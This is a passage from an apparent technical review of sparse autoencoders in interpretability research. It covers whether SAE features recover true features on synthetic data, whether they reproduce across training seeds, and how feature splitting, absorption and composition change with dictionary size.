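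One of the changes was an encoder that corrects its first estimate a few times. With more than three rounds of correction, it explained more variance but tracked the true features less well, the same pattern as in Matching Pursuit SAEs. Chanin suspects that some of the improvements help only on this dataset. On real language models, the new encoder either failed or brought no clear benefit.

### From synthetic data to real networks

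Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their data as a best case, since every feature is a direction and the activation vectors are sparse sums. They argue that a design that fails under these conditions has little hope of working on a language model. Real activations may well be harder to decompose. Shi and colleagues list two possible reasons: some features may follow curves instead of straight lines, and some of the activity may not be sparse.

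Synthetic data can also be harder than a language model's activations, although the argument depends on their being easier in every respect. With k active features of strength 1 in d dimensions, the typical interference in a reading is √(k/d). This is 0.45 in the data of Korznikov and colleagues, about 0.35 in Plascencia's, 0.28 in Choi and colleagues' and 0.21 in SynthSAEBench. In a language model with 100 active features in 4,000 dimensions, it would be 0.16. Training may also arrange a network's features to reduce interference, as it did in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, while synthetic features have random or nearly random directions.

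The failures therefore show that an SAE can reconstruct its input well without finding the correct features, but not that SAEs trained on language models find few real features. Success on synthetic data does not guarantee success on language models either. TopK's advantage in the synthetic experiment by Korznikov and colleagues did not carry over to Gemma-2-2B, where TopK SAEs with frozen parts again did nearly as well as fully trained ones.

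An SAE is most likely to miss rare features, since they contribute little to the average reconstruction error. So if an SAE has no latent for a rare concept, this is only weak evidence that the network does not represent it.

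## Whether repeated training finds the same features

Researchers don't know a language model's true features, but they can train a second SAE on the same activation vectors and compare the two dictionaries. Each SAE starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. If the data determine the features, SAEs that differ only in their seeds should learn the same dictionary.

### Matching two dictionaries

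Latents have no natural order, so latent 17 in one run may correspond to latent 9,204 in another. Researchers usually match latents across runs by comparing their directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

The simplest rule pairs each latent with the most similar one in the other dictionary, but several latents can then have the same partner. A one-to-one matching avoids this, but picking the closest pair first doesn't always give the highest total similarity. Suppose latent a1 has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with b1 and b2, and a2 has similarities of 0.8 and 0.1 with them. Pairing a1 with b1 leaves a2 with b2, for a total of 1.0, while the other matching gives 1.6. The Hungarian algorithm finds the matching with the highest total without trying every possibility, but it is slow for large dictionaries. The research group EleutherAI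 needed eight hours and more than 300 GB of memory to run it on 131,000 latents.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) run the matching algorithm twice, once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions. They count a latent as shared if it gets the same partner both times and both similarities are at least 0.7. EleutherAI had chosen this threshold because it excludes over 99% of the latents for which the two matchings disagree.

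Unrelated latents almost never reach a cosine similarity of 0.7 by chance. Among 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest to a given direction typically has a similarity of about 0.16. But a similarity of 0.7 means an angle of about 46 degrees, so two latents can count as the same feature while pointing in noticeably different directions.

### How much two runs have in common

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of a feedforward block in Pythia-160M. Every run used the same 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. Two runs shared 42% of their latents. EleutherAI reported 53% in an earlier post for what appears to be the same comparison. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the shared portion was 30%.

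The matched pairs fell into two groups, one with high similarity and one with low. Adding more runs confirmed that some latents are more likely to recur than others. With nine runs, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each run, only about 1% would have had no counterpart.

Many of the latents without a counterpart still had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Given only a description of this latent, a language model could predict with 86.5% accuracy which texts activated it, yet the latent matched to it in another run had a similarity of only 0.10. A single run can therefore miss features that people would find interpretable.

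Training SAEs from the same seed can hide how much their features depend on the seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from the developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind, that all its SAEs started from the same seed. Similar latents in two of those SAEs may partly reflect their common starting point.

A larger study found much more agreement. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a latent with a similarity of at least 0.7. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of them. This is comparable to the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found, since both figures give the average share of one run's latents that another run also contains. Their setups were very different:

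| | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia-160M | GPT-2 |
| Activation vectors | output of the sixth feedforward block | residual stream at layer 7 |
| Latents | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 1 billion |
| Matching | one-to-one, on encoder and decoder | nearest latent, on decoder only |
| Average share found in another run | 42% | 75% |

One-to-one matching explains little of the gap. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched to the Hungarian algorithm, which matches latents one to one, the set of matched latents hardly changed. Paulo and Belrose also found little difference between the two matching rules. Requiring the encoder weights to match as well may matter more, because it can only lower the number of matched latents.

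The amount of training should have given Paulo and Belrose the higher overlap, since they found that longer training increased it. They also found less overlap in GPT-2's residual stream than in its feedforward blocks, so the choice of activation vectors doesn't obviously explain the difference either. The likely remaining causes are the model, the dictionary size and the encoder requirement, but neither group varied all of these separately.

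Increasing the dictionary size can raise or lower the share of features that reappear across training runs. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap between runs fell as the dictionary grew. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent unstable if it reappears in at most 5% of other runs. When they increased the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the unstable share rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M but fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2.

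Both groups found that increasing the number of active latents in a TopK SAE made its features less consistent across training runs. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found an extreme case in the small model Pythia-70M. When they raised the number of active latents from 64 to 256, out of 8,192, the share of all latents with a counterpart in both of the other runs fell from 64% to 3.4%. Most latents in the SAEs with 256 active latents had stopped activating, but even among the rest the share was only about 16%.

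### Which latents reappear

In the main experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, about half the latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about a tenth were unstable. Switching off a random group of stable latents reduced reconstruction quality much more than switching off four times as many unstable ones. It also worsened GPT-2's predictions more when the reconstruction replaced the original activation vector.

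The unstable group was larger because its latents activate less often, on about 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable latents. With four times as many latents, it still had about 1.6 times as many activations in total. Rarity therefore does not explain why switching off the unstable latents had so little effect.

Stable and unstable latents also tended to respond to different patterns. Automatically generated descriptions of unstable latents often referred to spelling, such as words beginning with "Tro", while those of stable latents more often referred to phrases and grammatical roles. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable latents. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone.

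Common features generally recur more reliably across training runs than rare ones. For TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) reports an average similarity of 0.51 between matched latents that were active less than about twice per million tokens, compared with 0.96 for the most common latents. The paper's synthetic experiments suggest a reason. When a dictionary was too small for all the features, common groups of features got more than their proportional share of the latents. A group half as common as another got only about 38% as many latents, so more of its features competed for each one.

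However, how often a latent is active is, on its own, a poor predictor of whether it reappears across runs. Paulo and Belrose found many latents without counterparts that were active more often than latents present in every run. Lim and colleagues tried to predict stability from measurements on a single run, without training several. Their score is the probability that a random stable latent ranks above a random unstable one, so guessing gives 0.5. Frequency scored 0.61, and a combination of six measurements scored 0.87.

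The best single predictor of whether a latent would reappear was crowding, the average similarity between the latent and its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary. It scored 0.82, and latents in crowded regions were more likely to reappear. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to offer many alternative sets of directions.

A latent in a crowded region might also match one from another run just because the two happen to be close. To check for this, Lim and colleagues compared when matched latents were active. The activations of stable latents typically had a correlation of 0.90 with those of their counterparts, and almost no correlation with those of their second-best matches. Counterparts agreed even more closely in the most crowded regions, so most matches there were genuine.

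### Many sets of directions for one concept

When a latent from one training run doesn't appear in another, the second run may still represent the same information with different directions. This can happen if a concept occupies a plane or a larger subspace instead of a single line.

Suppose a network represents the time of day as a point on a circle, and the data are spread evenly around it. Three vectors f1, f2 and f3, spaced 120 degrees apart, can describe every point on the circle with non-negative strengths and at most two active latents. So can their opposites, −f1, −f2 and −f3, which form the same arrangement rotated by 60 degrees. By symmetry, both dictionaries have the same average sparsity and L1 penalty, so the training loss is the same for both.

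But each direction in the first dictionary has a similarity of only 0.5 with its nearest neighbors in the second. With a threshold of 0.7, two SAEs that learned these dictionaries would have no latents in common, even though both reconstruct the circle perfectly. The threshold can also hide differences. If each dictionary had four evenly spaced directions and one dictionary were rotated by 45 degrees from the other, each direction would have a similarity of 0.707 with its nearest neighbors, and every latent would count as shared.

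In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved arrangements of this kind in Llama 3.1 8B. They use "manifold" to mean a curved shape with few dimensions, such as a circle or a bent sheet. Days of the week lay around a loop, and colors on a bowl-shaped surface. Moving an activation vector step by step between the centers for two neighboring values, such as Wednesday and Thursday, changed the model's predictions smoothly. The model's later layers therefore respond to positions on the curve.

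Bhalla and colleagues describe several ways an SAE can represent a manifold. In capture, a few latents span the whole subspace that contains the manifold, and how strongly each one activates gives the position on it. In tiling, each latent covers one section of the manifold. In SAEs of five designs, they found a mixture of the two, which they call dilution, where many latents overlap and far outnumber the dimensions of the manifold's subspace. For example, some latents for calendar years responded to the last digit, while others responded to the decade.

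Bhalla and colleagues argue that dictionaries differ between runs because many tilings of the same manifold are equally good, but they did not compare runs to test this. Gerasimov and colleagues provide some evidence for a broader version of the idea, in which every run finds the same subspace but the unstable latents represent it with different directions.

Unstable latents occupied an effective 59–65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for equally large groups of stable latents. The effective number of dimensions was computed from the entropy of the singular values, much as Bereska and colleagues count effective features. The main directions of the unstable latents in one run also accounted for most of the variation among unstable latents in other runs, almost as much as those runs' own main directions did.

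This subspace has roughly 450 to 500 effective dimensions out of 768, so even a random subspace of that size would contain about 60% of the squared length of a typical vector. The close match between runs is evidence that they share this subspace, but it is much too large to represent a single concept like the time of day. It could consist of many small subspaces, each with its own ambiguity, but the measurements do not separate them.

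Gerasimov and colleagues also showed with synthetic data that low-dimensional features can cause instability. Their data had 32 dimensions, with 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered nearly all of the 80 in every run, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Rotation within the plane can't fully explain this, because if 20 latents were spread around the plane, almost any other direction in it would lie within 46 degrees of one of them and count as a match. Many of the learned latents must have pointed partly out of the plane, or the SAEs must have used only a few directions within it.

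If single latents are the wrong unit for some concepts, researchers could compare groups of latents instead. Bhalla and colleagues find such groups by looking for latents that are active together much more or less often than expected from how often each is active. This method recovered groups for temperature and color, but grouping latents by the similarity of their directions did not. Latents that respond to several concepts can still blur the groups, and Bhalla and colleagues describe the method as a workaround.

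### More data and longer training

More training makes runs agree more, up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first, then leveled off at about 8%. Further training in this setting would probably not have removed the remaining instability.

An SAE can reconstruct its input well long before its latents stabilize. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, SAEs trained on 25 to 50 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference. The table gives the percentage of latents each SAE shares with the reference, counted by the same strict rule that Paulo and Belrose use.

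| Training tokens | BatchTopK SAE | ReLU SAE with L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

At 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder matchings for the BatchTopK SAE already agreed on a partner for 67% of latents, but nearly all of these pairs were below the 0.7 threshold. The two matchings can therefore agree on a latent's best available partner even when training has not recovered the same direction.

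Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, given enough data, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of it will learn the same features as one trained on all of it. The theorem assumes that training finds the best possible solution and that this solution is unique apart from the order of the latents. Differences between seeds call these assumptions into question, so more data alone does not guarantee that two SAEs will learn the same features.

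The percentages in the table may overstate how well the data determine the features. In two of the three examples of matched latents that Ghosh and colleagues give, the latents have the same position in both dictionaries (2782 for one pair and 1507 for the other). With thousands of possible positions, this would be very unlikely unless the SAEs had started from the same random weights. It is also unclear how much of the remaining disagreement comes from a lack of data, because there is no comparison between two SAEs trained on 500 million tokens with different seeds.

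### Making dictionaries agree

The choice of SAE design strongly affects agreement between training runs, but the more stable designs tend to reconstruct less accurately. Gerasimov and colleagues found the following on GPT-2, with 16,384 latents in every case.

| Design | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
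| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several different numbers of active latents. The older L1 design was the most stable, and Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between runs with L1 than with TopK. However, the L1 design needed 91 active latents to reconstruct about as well as a TopK SAE with 32. Paulo and Belrose suggest that TopK is less stable because a small change in the weights can abruptly change which latents are active, which may create more separate solutions where training can get stuck.

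Song and colleagues found the opposite order on Pythia-160M, with TopK SAEs more similar across training runs than standard L1 SAEs. They averaged the similarity over all matched pairs without a threshold, so the many L1 latents that were almost never active lowered the L1 average. The comparison therefore depends partly on how well training keeps latents active.

Another approach is to combine several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training on about 2 million tokens, the new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. Its scores rose slightly for concept detection (from 0.656 to 0.673) and for automatic descriptions (from 0.818 to 0.850). They fell slightly on two tests that switch latents off, although Chanin found those tests unreliable.

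The main drawback is having to train extra SAEs, though a modest number was enough to fill most of the dictionary with stable latents. The further training also made some latents less reproducible, which Gerasimov and colleagues take as a sign that less stable directions can be useful for reconstruction.

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) restrict the directions that an SAE can learn. Each direction must be a weighted average of real activation vectors, with non-negative weights. Using every activation vector would be impractical, so they first reduce the data to 32,000 cluster centers. A relaxed version lets each direction move slightly away from these averages.

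On the vision model DINOv2, the relaxed version raised the average similarity between runs from 0.54 for an ordinary TopK SAE to 0.93, while explained variance fell only from 89.5% to 89.3%. Fel and colleagues also made images by combining four objects and checked whether single latents could detect each object. Accuracy rose from 81% to 94%, which suggests that the restriction improved the latents as well as their stability.

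The directions also became more alike. The dictionary's coherence rose from 0.73 to 0.97, so at least one pair of latents had nearly identical directions. About 17% of the dictionary's total squared length lay along one common direction, compared with 0.7% for TopK. This weakens the guarantees that sparse codes are unique.

Part of the stability may come from the starting point. In Fel and colleagues' pseudocode, training begins with a fixed matrix that sets each direction to one of the cluster centers, so runs that use the same centers start with identical dictionaries. The method may be harder to apply to language models. Gerasimov and colleagues tried it on text and could not get competitive reconstructions.

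Nelson and colleagues also modified the SAE to try to make separate runs learn the same features. Song and colleagues argue that the whole field should prioritize such work, and that researchers should routinely report how consistent their SAEs' features are between runs. Otherwise, researchers have to interpret the latents again for every new SAE, and an explanation of the network's behavior may depend on chance in a single training run.

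Paulo and Belrose instead recommend treating an SAE as a useful way to divide up activation space, not as a complete list of the features a model uses. Song and colleagues reply that even such a division is more useful if it can be reproduced, and that good agreement is possible. Their TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M reached an average similarity of 0.80. They got this result by searching for the training settings that gave the highest agreement, so SAEs tuned for other purposes may agree less.

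### Why agreement does not make a feature real

A method can give nearly the same result every time and still describe the data poorly. Fel and colleagues also tested two older dictionary-learning methods, both forms of matrix factorization. They were as stable as the archetypal SAE, with average similarities of about 0.93, but explained only 67% and 55% of the variance. Principal component analysis is a simpler example, because it normally returns the same directions from the same data, whether or not the network uses them.

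Song and colleagues compared agreement between runs with recovery of the true features in synthetic data. In their first test, the data had 16 features in eight dimensions, and the SAE had 16 latents. The average similarity with the true features was 0.97 for the TopK SAE and 0.63 for the standard SAE, with similar values for agreement between runs. Two unrelated sets of 16 random directions in eight dimensions would score about 0.6 after matching, so the standard SAE had recovered almost nothing.

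When the SAE had 160 latents for 80 features, its similarity to the true features was 0.95, but the agreement between runs was only 0.77. Each run used the extra latents differently. Disagreement between runs therefore does not prove that an SAE has missed the true features. The tests could not reveal the opposite error, in which runs agree but all merge features that always occur together, because the data contained no such features.

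Agreement between training runs shows that latents depend on more than their starting weights. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, very few latents were stable across runs. Many latents still received convincing automatic descriptions, so the descriptions alone would not have revealed the problem.

Structure that every run finds may still come from the text or from the way SAEs are built, and later layers may not use it. In most of these studies, the runs also used the same data in the same order, which probably makes their latents easier to match. Lim and colleagues point out that their strongest evidence, the 0.90 correlation between the activations of matched latents, shows only that the latents respond to the same inputs, not that changing them would have the same effect on the model.

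## How the units change with dictionary size

Whoever trains an SAE has to choose how many latents it gets. If a network has one definite list of features, a larger dictionary should keep the features that a smaller one found and add those it missed. In practice, larger dictionaries do add features, but they also break up some of the old ones, in three main ways:

- **Splitting:** several specific latents take the place of one general latent.
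- **Absorption:** a general latent stays in the dictionary but goes silent on some of the inputs it should respond to, because a more specific latent takes over there.
- **Composition:** one latent represents a combination of features that could each have had their own.

### Splitting

Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger SAE, separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters replaced it. Similarly, *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports separate latents for words that start with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L". The paper doesn't treat such splits as a problem, because both latents are easy to recognize and together cover the original concept.

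A split may reflect a distinction that the network makes, but it can also occur when the data has no further features. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues, who drew points from two round clouds in 100 dimensions, giving the data only two true features. Over a wide range of sparsity penalties, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower training loss than the best two-latent dictionary. The extra latents can presumably fit some of the random scatter within each cloud.

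### Absorption

Absorption can occur when one feature implies another. The word "short" starts with S, so a feature for "short" is active only when a feature for "starts with S" is too. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this situation with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, all of strength 1. A parent feature was active on 25% of samples, and its child was active on 5%, always together with the parent. The SAE had four latents, matching the number of features.

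When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. With the hierarchy, the parent's latent did not activate when the child was present, and the child's latent pointed along the sum of the two directions. Separate latents would also reconstruct the data perfectly, but with a higher L1 penalty. On a sample with both features, two separate latents have a total activation of 2, while one unit-length latent along the sum has an activation of √2, or about 1.41. Averaged over all samples, this absorption lowers the total activation from 0.30 to 0.27. The features are perpendicular, so absorption does not require superposition, as Shi and colleagues point out.

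Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B. One latent responded to most words starting with S but not to "short", which had its own latent. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. Switching it off greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short", but doing so after removing the "starts with S" component from its direction had no significant effect.

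Someone who looks only at the inputs that most strongly activate the main latent would not notice the gap. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Shi and colleagues put the highest average rates at about 35% of the words a supervised classifier gets right. The exact rate is uncertain. Chanin and colleagues think their measure misses cases, since it counts only those where a single latent takes over completely. Shi and colleagues note that the measure depends on hand-set thresholds and that nobody has estimated its false positives. The language-model tests also cover only the first letters of words.

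According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), absorption is a split in which the general latent comes to mean "none of the specific cases". For example, a latent for words that start with S comes to represent only those that have no latent of their own. In both absorption and splitting, latents that used to be active together become mutually exclusive.

A dictionary can also be too coarse. With too few latents, an SAE may merge correlated features into one, which researchers call hedging. A strong sparsity penalty can have a similar effect. *HiPACE* (2026) considers a group of c active child features that share a parent direction and each differ from it by an amount α. Representing only the parent adds about c·α² to the reconstruction error but saves c − 1 active latents. It is therefore the cheaper option when the penalty per latent exceeds α²·c/(c − 1). (*HiPACE*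 calls this absorption too, although here the parent replaces the children.)

### Composition

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates composition with a hypothetical network that represents three colors and three shapes along six perpendicular directions. Every input is one shape in one color. The activation vector for a blue square is the blue direction plus the square direction. A dictionary can have six latents, one for each color and one for each shape, or nine latents, one for each combination.

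| | Six latents | Nine latents |
|---|---|---|
| What the latents represent | 3 colors and 3 shapes | 9 colored shapes |
| Active latents per input | 2 | 1 |
| Total activation per input | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

Both dictionaries describe the data exactly, but the one with nine latents has a lower sparsity penalty. An SAE can only learn that dictionary if it has enough latents. With 100 colors and 100 shapes, it needs 200 latents to represent each color and shape separately, but 10,000 to represent every combination. Making a dictionary larger can therefore produce more latents that represent combinations.

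The example works only if color and shape always have the same strength. If each strength varies independently between 0 and 1, a blue-square latent can only reproduce equal amounts of blue and square. The nine-latent dictionary with one active latent then leaves an error of 12.5% of the average squared length, while the six-latent dictionary still reconstructs the input exactly. Whether composition lowers the training loss in this case depends on the size of the sparsity penalty.

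### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning features that are unique, complete and impossible to break into smaller parts. They trained eight SAEs, ranging in size from 768 to 98,304 latents, on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. Since the layer has 768 dimensions, the overcompleteness ratio M/d ranged from 1 to 128.

Stitching is a test of completeness that adds a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. The error should fall if the smaller SAE lacks the latent's information. It should rise if the smaller SAE already has a similar latent, because the reconstruction then includes the same contribution twice.

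Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted them by cosine similarity. They called a latent in the larger SAE novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was at most 0.7, and a reconstruction latent otherwise. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask report the results of adding each latent from a 1,536-latent SAE to one with 768 latents.

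| | Novel latents | Reconstruction latents |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered the error | 628 | 281 |
| Raised the error | 29 | 598 |

One novel latent responded to "make sure". Its closest match in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.35, and the smaller SAE's error rose about twice as much as the larger one's on inputs that activated the latent.

Adding all 657 novel latents reduced the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%. But it also raised the average number of active latents from 35 to 53, which can reduce the error even if the added latents represent no new concepts. The full SAE with 1,536 latents had an 18% lower error with only about 40 active. Differences between training runs can't explain most of the novel latents. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a counterpart above the threshold, versus 57% in this comparison between sizes.

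The 0.7 threshold is less well founded. Bussmann and Leask call it somewhat arbitrary, and for Gemma-2-2B the effect on the error changed at a similarity of about 0.4. The similarities vary continuously, so there is no sharp boundary between the two groups. Still, the experiments are good evidence that the smaller SAEs were incomplete.

Reconstruction latents from the larger SAE can replace their counterparts in the smaller one, which usually reduces the number of active latents. In some cases, two specific latents replaced one general latent, as in ordinary splitting. In others, one latent from the larger SAE resembled several in the smaller one, as a latent for blue squares would resemble both the latent for blue and the latent for squares.

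### Taking latents apart

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose inputs are the dictionary directions of another SAE instead of activation vectors. They trained it on the 49,152 directions of one of the GPT-2 dictionaries. The meta-SAE had 2,304 entries, called meta-latents, and used about four of them for each direction. It explained 55% of the variance in the directions.

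The best-known example is a latent for Albert Einstein. Bart, Michael and Patrick, in *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, list its parts and their weights:

| Meta-latent | Weight |
|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 |
| Astronomy | 0.25 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 |

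Bart and colleagues also traced a latent for the word "talk" in the SAE with 24,576 latents. It had only one part, for talking and speaking. In the SAE with 49,152 latents, it was replaced by seven latents with more specific meanings. Most of these combined the original part with others, such as one for verbs at the start of a sentence. The meta-SAE used here was trained on directions from all eight dictionaries, so latents that recur across sizes were more common in its training data. Bart and colleagues suspect this is one reason the recurring latents got meta-latents of their own.

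Leask and colleagues tested whether a latent's parts matched the whole by giving GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the parts and asking it to pick the latent from five descriptions. It was right 73% of the time on 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The four wrong options were random latents, so roughly matching the topic was often enough. The parts "scientist" and "German" would distinguish a latent for Einstein from one for rugby or Android phones, but probably not from one for Max Planck.

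The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest direction from a smaller SAE and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction became only slightly worse. They conclude that latents in large SAEs are often compositions of latents from smaller ones.

The 55% figure is far above chance. By a rough estimate, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of a vector's squared length in 768 dimensions. The latents therefore share a great deal of structure, but the remaining 45% means that, on average, a latent is not simply the sum of its listed parts. In the colored-shapes example, by contrast, the six original directions would explain all nine combined directions exactly.

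The unexplained part could include other shared features that the limit of about four meta-latents left out, errors in the learned directions, or something specific to the latent. If the Einstein latent's six parts were perpendicular, they would account for only 37% of the squared length of its direction, since that is the sum of their squared weights. Much of the rest may represent Einstein himself, in which case the latent would combine a feature for Einstein with more general ones.

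The percentage also depends on the size of the meta-SAE. One with 49,152 entries could give every latent its own meta-latent and explain everything, so researchers must still choose a dictionary size. Bart and colleagues do not claim that meta-latents are the fundamental units of the network's computation, and suggest that "Einstein" may sometimes be the more useful unit.

Shi and colleagues point out that decomposing dictionary directions does not show what the network does with the parts. In a small intervention, Bart and colleagues changed some of the meta-latents for Tokyo and got GPT-2 to favor French as the city's language and the euro as its currency, while still placing the city in Japan. This suggests that some parts can be changed separately, but Bart and colleagues describe the work as an informal case study, and it covered only three cities.

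### A theory in which larger dictionaries help

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, start from the opposite possibility, that a network has a fixed list of basic features, which they call atoms. They assume every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most k of M atomic directions, with non-negative strengths. They also assume the directions satisfy the lower bound of the restricted isometry condition for groups of 2k directions.

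Their uniqueness theorem also requires the data to be rich. Every set of k atoms must occur together, with strengths that vary enough to fill all k dimensions. Earlier uniqueness results compared only dictionaries with the same size and sparsity, while this theorem lets both vary. For any dictionary that meets the same kind of isometry condition and describes the data exactly, it states that:

- The dictionary cannot describe every input with fewer than k active entries, however large it is.
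- If it has M entries and uses at most k at a time, it must be the atomic dictionary.
- If it has fewer than M entries, it must use at least 2k of them on some input.

The factor of two is easiest to see when k = 1. Each dictionary entry can then cover only one atom's line, so if there are fewer entries than atoms, at least one atom needs two entries.

The nine-latent dictionary for colored shapes uses one active entry instead of two, but this does not contradict the first statement because the data are not rich. Color and shape always have equal strength, so each combination fills only a line within its plane, and two colors never occur together. The theorem also does not cover dictionaries that have more than M entries and use k or more at a time, which may include some large SAEs.

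Real SAEs are usually too small to hold every atom and do not reconstruct their inputs exactly. For this case, Peng and colleagues prove what they call the recovery principle. Let pi be the fraction of inputs on which atom i is active, and number the atoms from most to least common. A dictionary with m entries, the correct k and a loss within a constant factor of the minimum approximately recovers every atom for which

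pi ≥ C·(pm+1 + … + pM)

where C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. The sum is the total frequency of the atoms that would not fit if the dictionary held only the m most common ones. As m grows, the sum shrinks, so the guarantee covers more and more atoms, starting with the most common. As in the earlier uniqueness results, any two atoms must sometimes occur apart.

The guarantee can be weak. If the frequency of the i-th atom is proportional to 1/i², the number of guaranteed atoms grows only as √m, where m is the number of latents. For 4,096 latents, that is about 64, ignoring the constant factor. The guarantee also applies only if training comes close to the best possible dictionary, which did not happen in Plascencia's experiments.

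A second version of the theorem covers hierarchies in which every parent atom has two children. A large enough dictionary then has separate latents that are active on nearly the same inputs as the parent and each child. This seems to rule out absorption when the strengths of parent and child vary separately, as the theorem assumes. In the toy data of Chanin and colleagues, both strengths were always 1, so the child's latent could take over the parent's entire contribution. If the parent is sometimes stronger and sometimes weaker than the child, one fixed direction cannot reproduce both exactly. Absorption and composition in real networks therefore both depend in part on how much the strengths of related features vary.

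### Tests on embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 (3,072 dimensions) and a Nemotron model from Nvidia (4,096 dimensions). Embedding models turn a text into a single vector for uses such as search. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on vectors for about 90 million texts, and raised the number of active latents from 32 in the smaller SAEs to 128 in the two largest.

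If larger dictionaries recover a growing list of atoms, many latents in a small SAE should recur in every larger one. With one-to-one matching and a minimum cosine similarity of 0.7, 73% of the Gemini latents and 69% of the Nemotron latents in the 4,096-entry SAEs had a match in all five larger SAEs. More common latents were generally more likely to recur.

Only 48% of the latents in the 32,768-latent Gemini SAE had matches in both larger SAEs. Most of this shortfall also appears without a change in size, since only 54% had a match in an SAE of the same size trained from another seed. In simulated data that fit the theory, 94–96% of latents recurred in every larger SAE, judged by a stricter threshold on when they were active. The results on real embeddings therefore support the prediction but fall well short of the ideal case.

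SAEs trained on different collections of text should also share features that are common in both. With 16,384 latents, pairs of SAEs shared 26–59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, the overlap was at most 15% and usually close to zero. This is a fairly weak baseline, because principal components can rotate freely when several directions have similar variance.

The third prediction is that general features lost to splitting return in larger dictionaries. Peng and colleagues looked for latents that detect the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological groups of species. On average, dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 latents gave the best detection at every level of these hierarchies. The table follows the latent for words starting with "a" in the Gemini SAEs and gives the fraction of words with each longer prefix that activated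 it.

| Latents | Active latents | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 32 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 128 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

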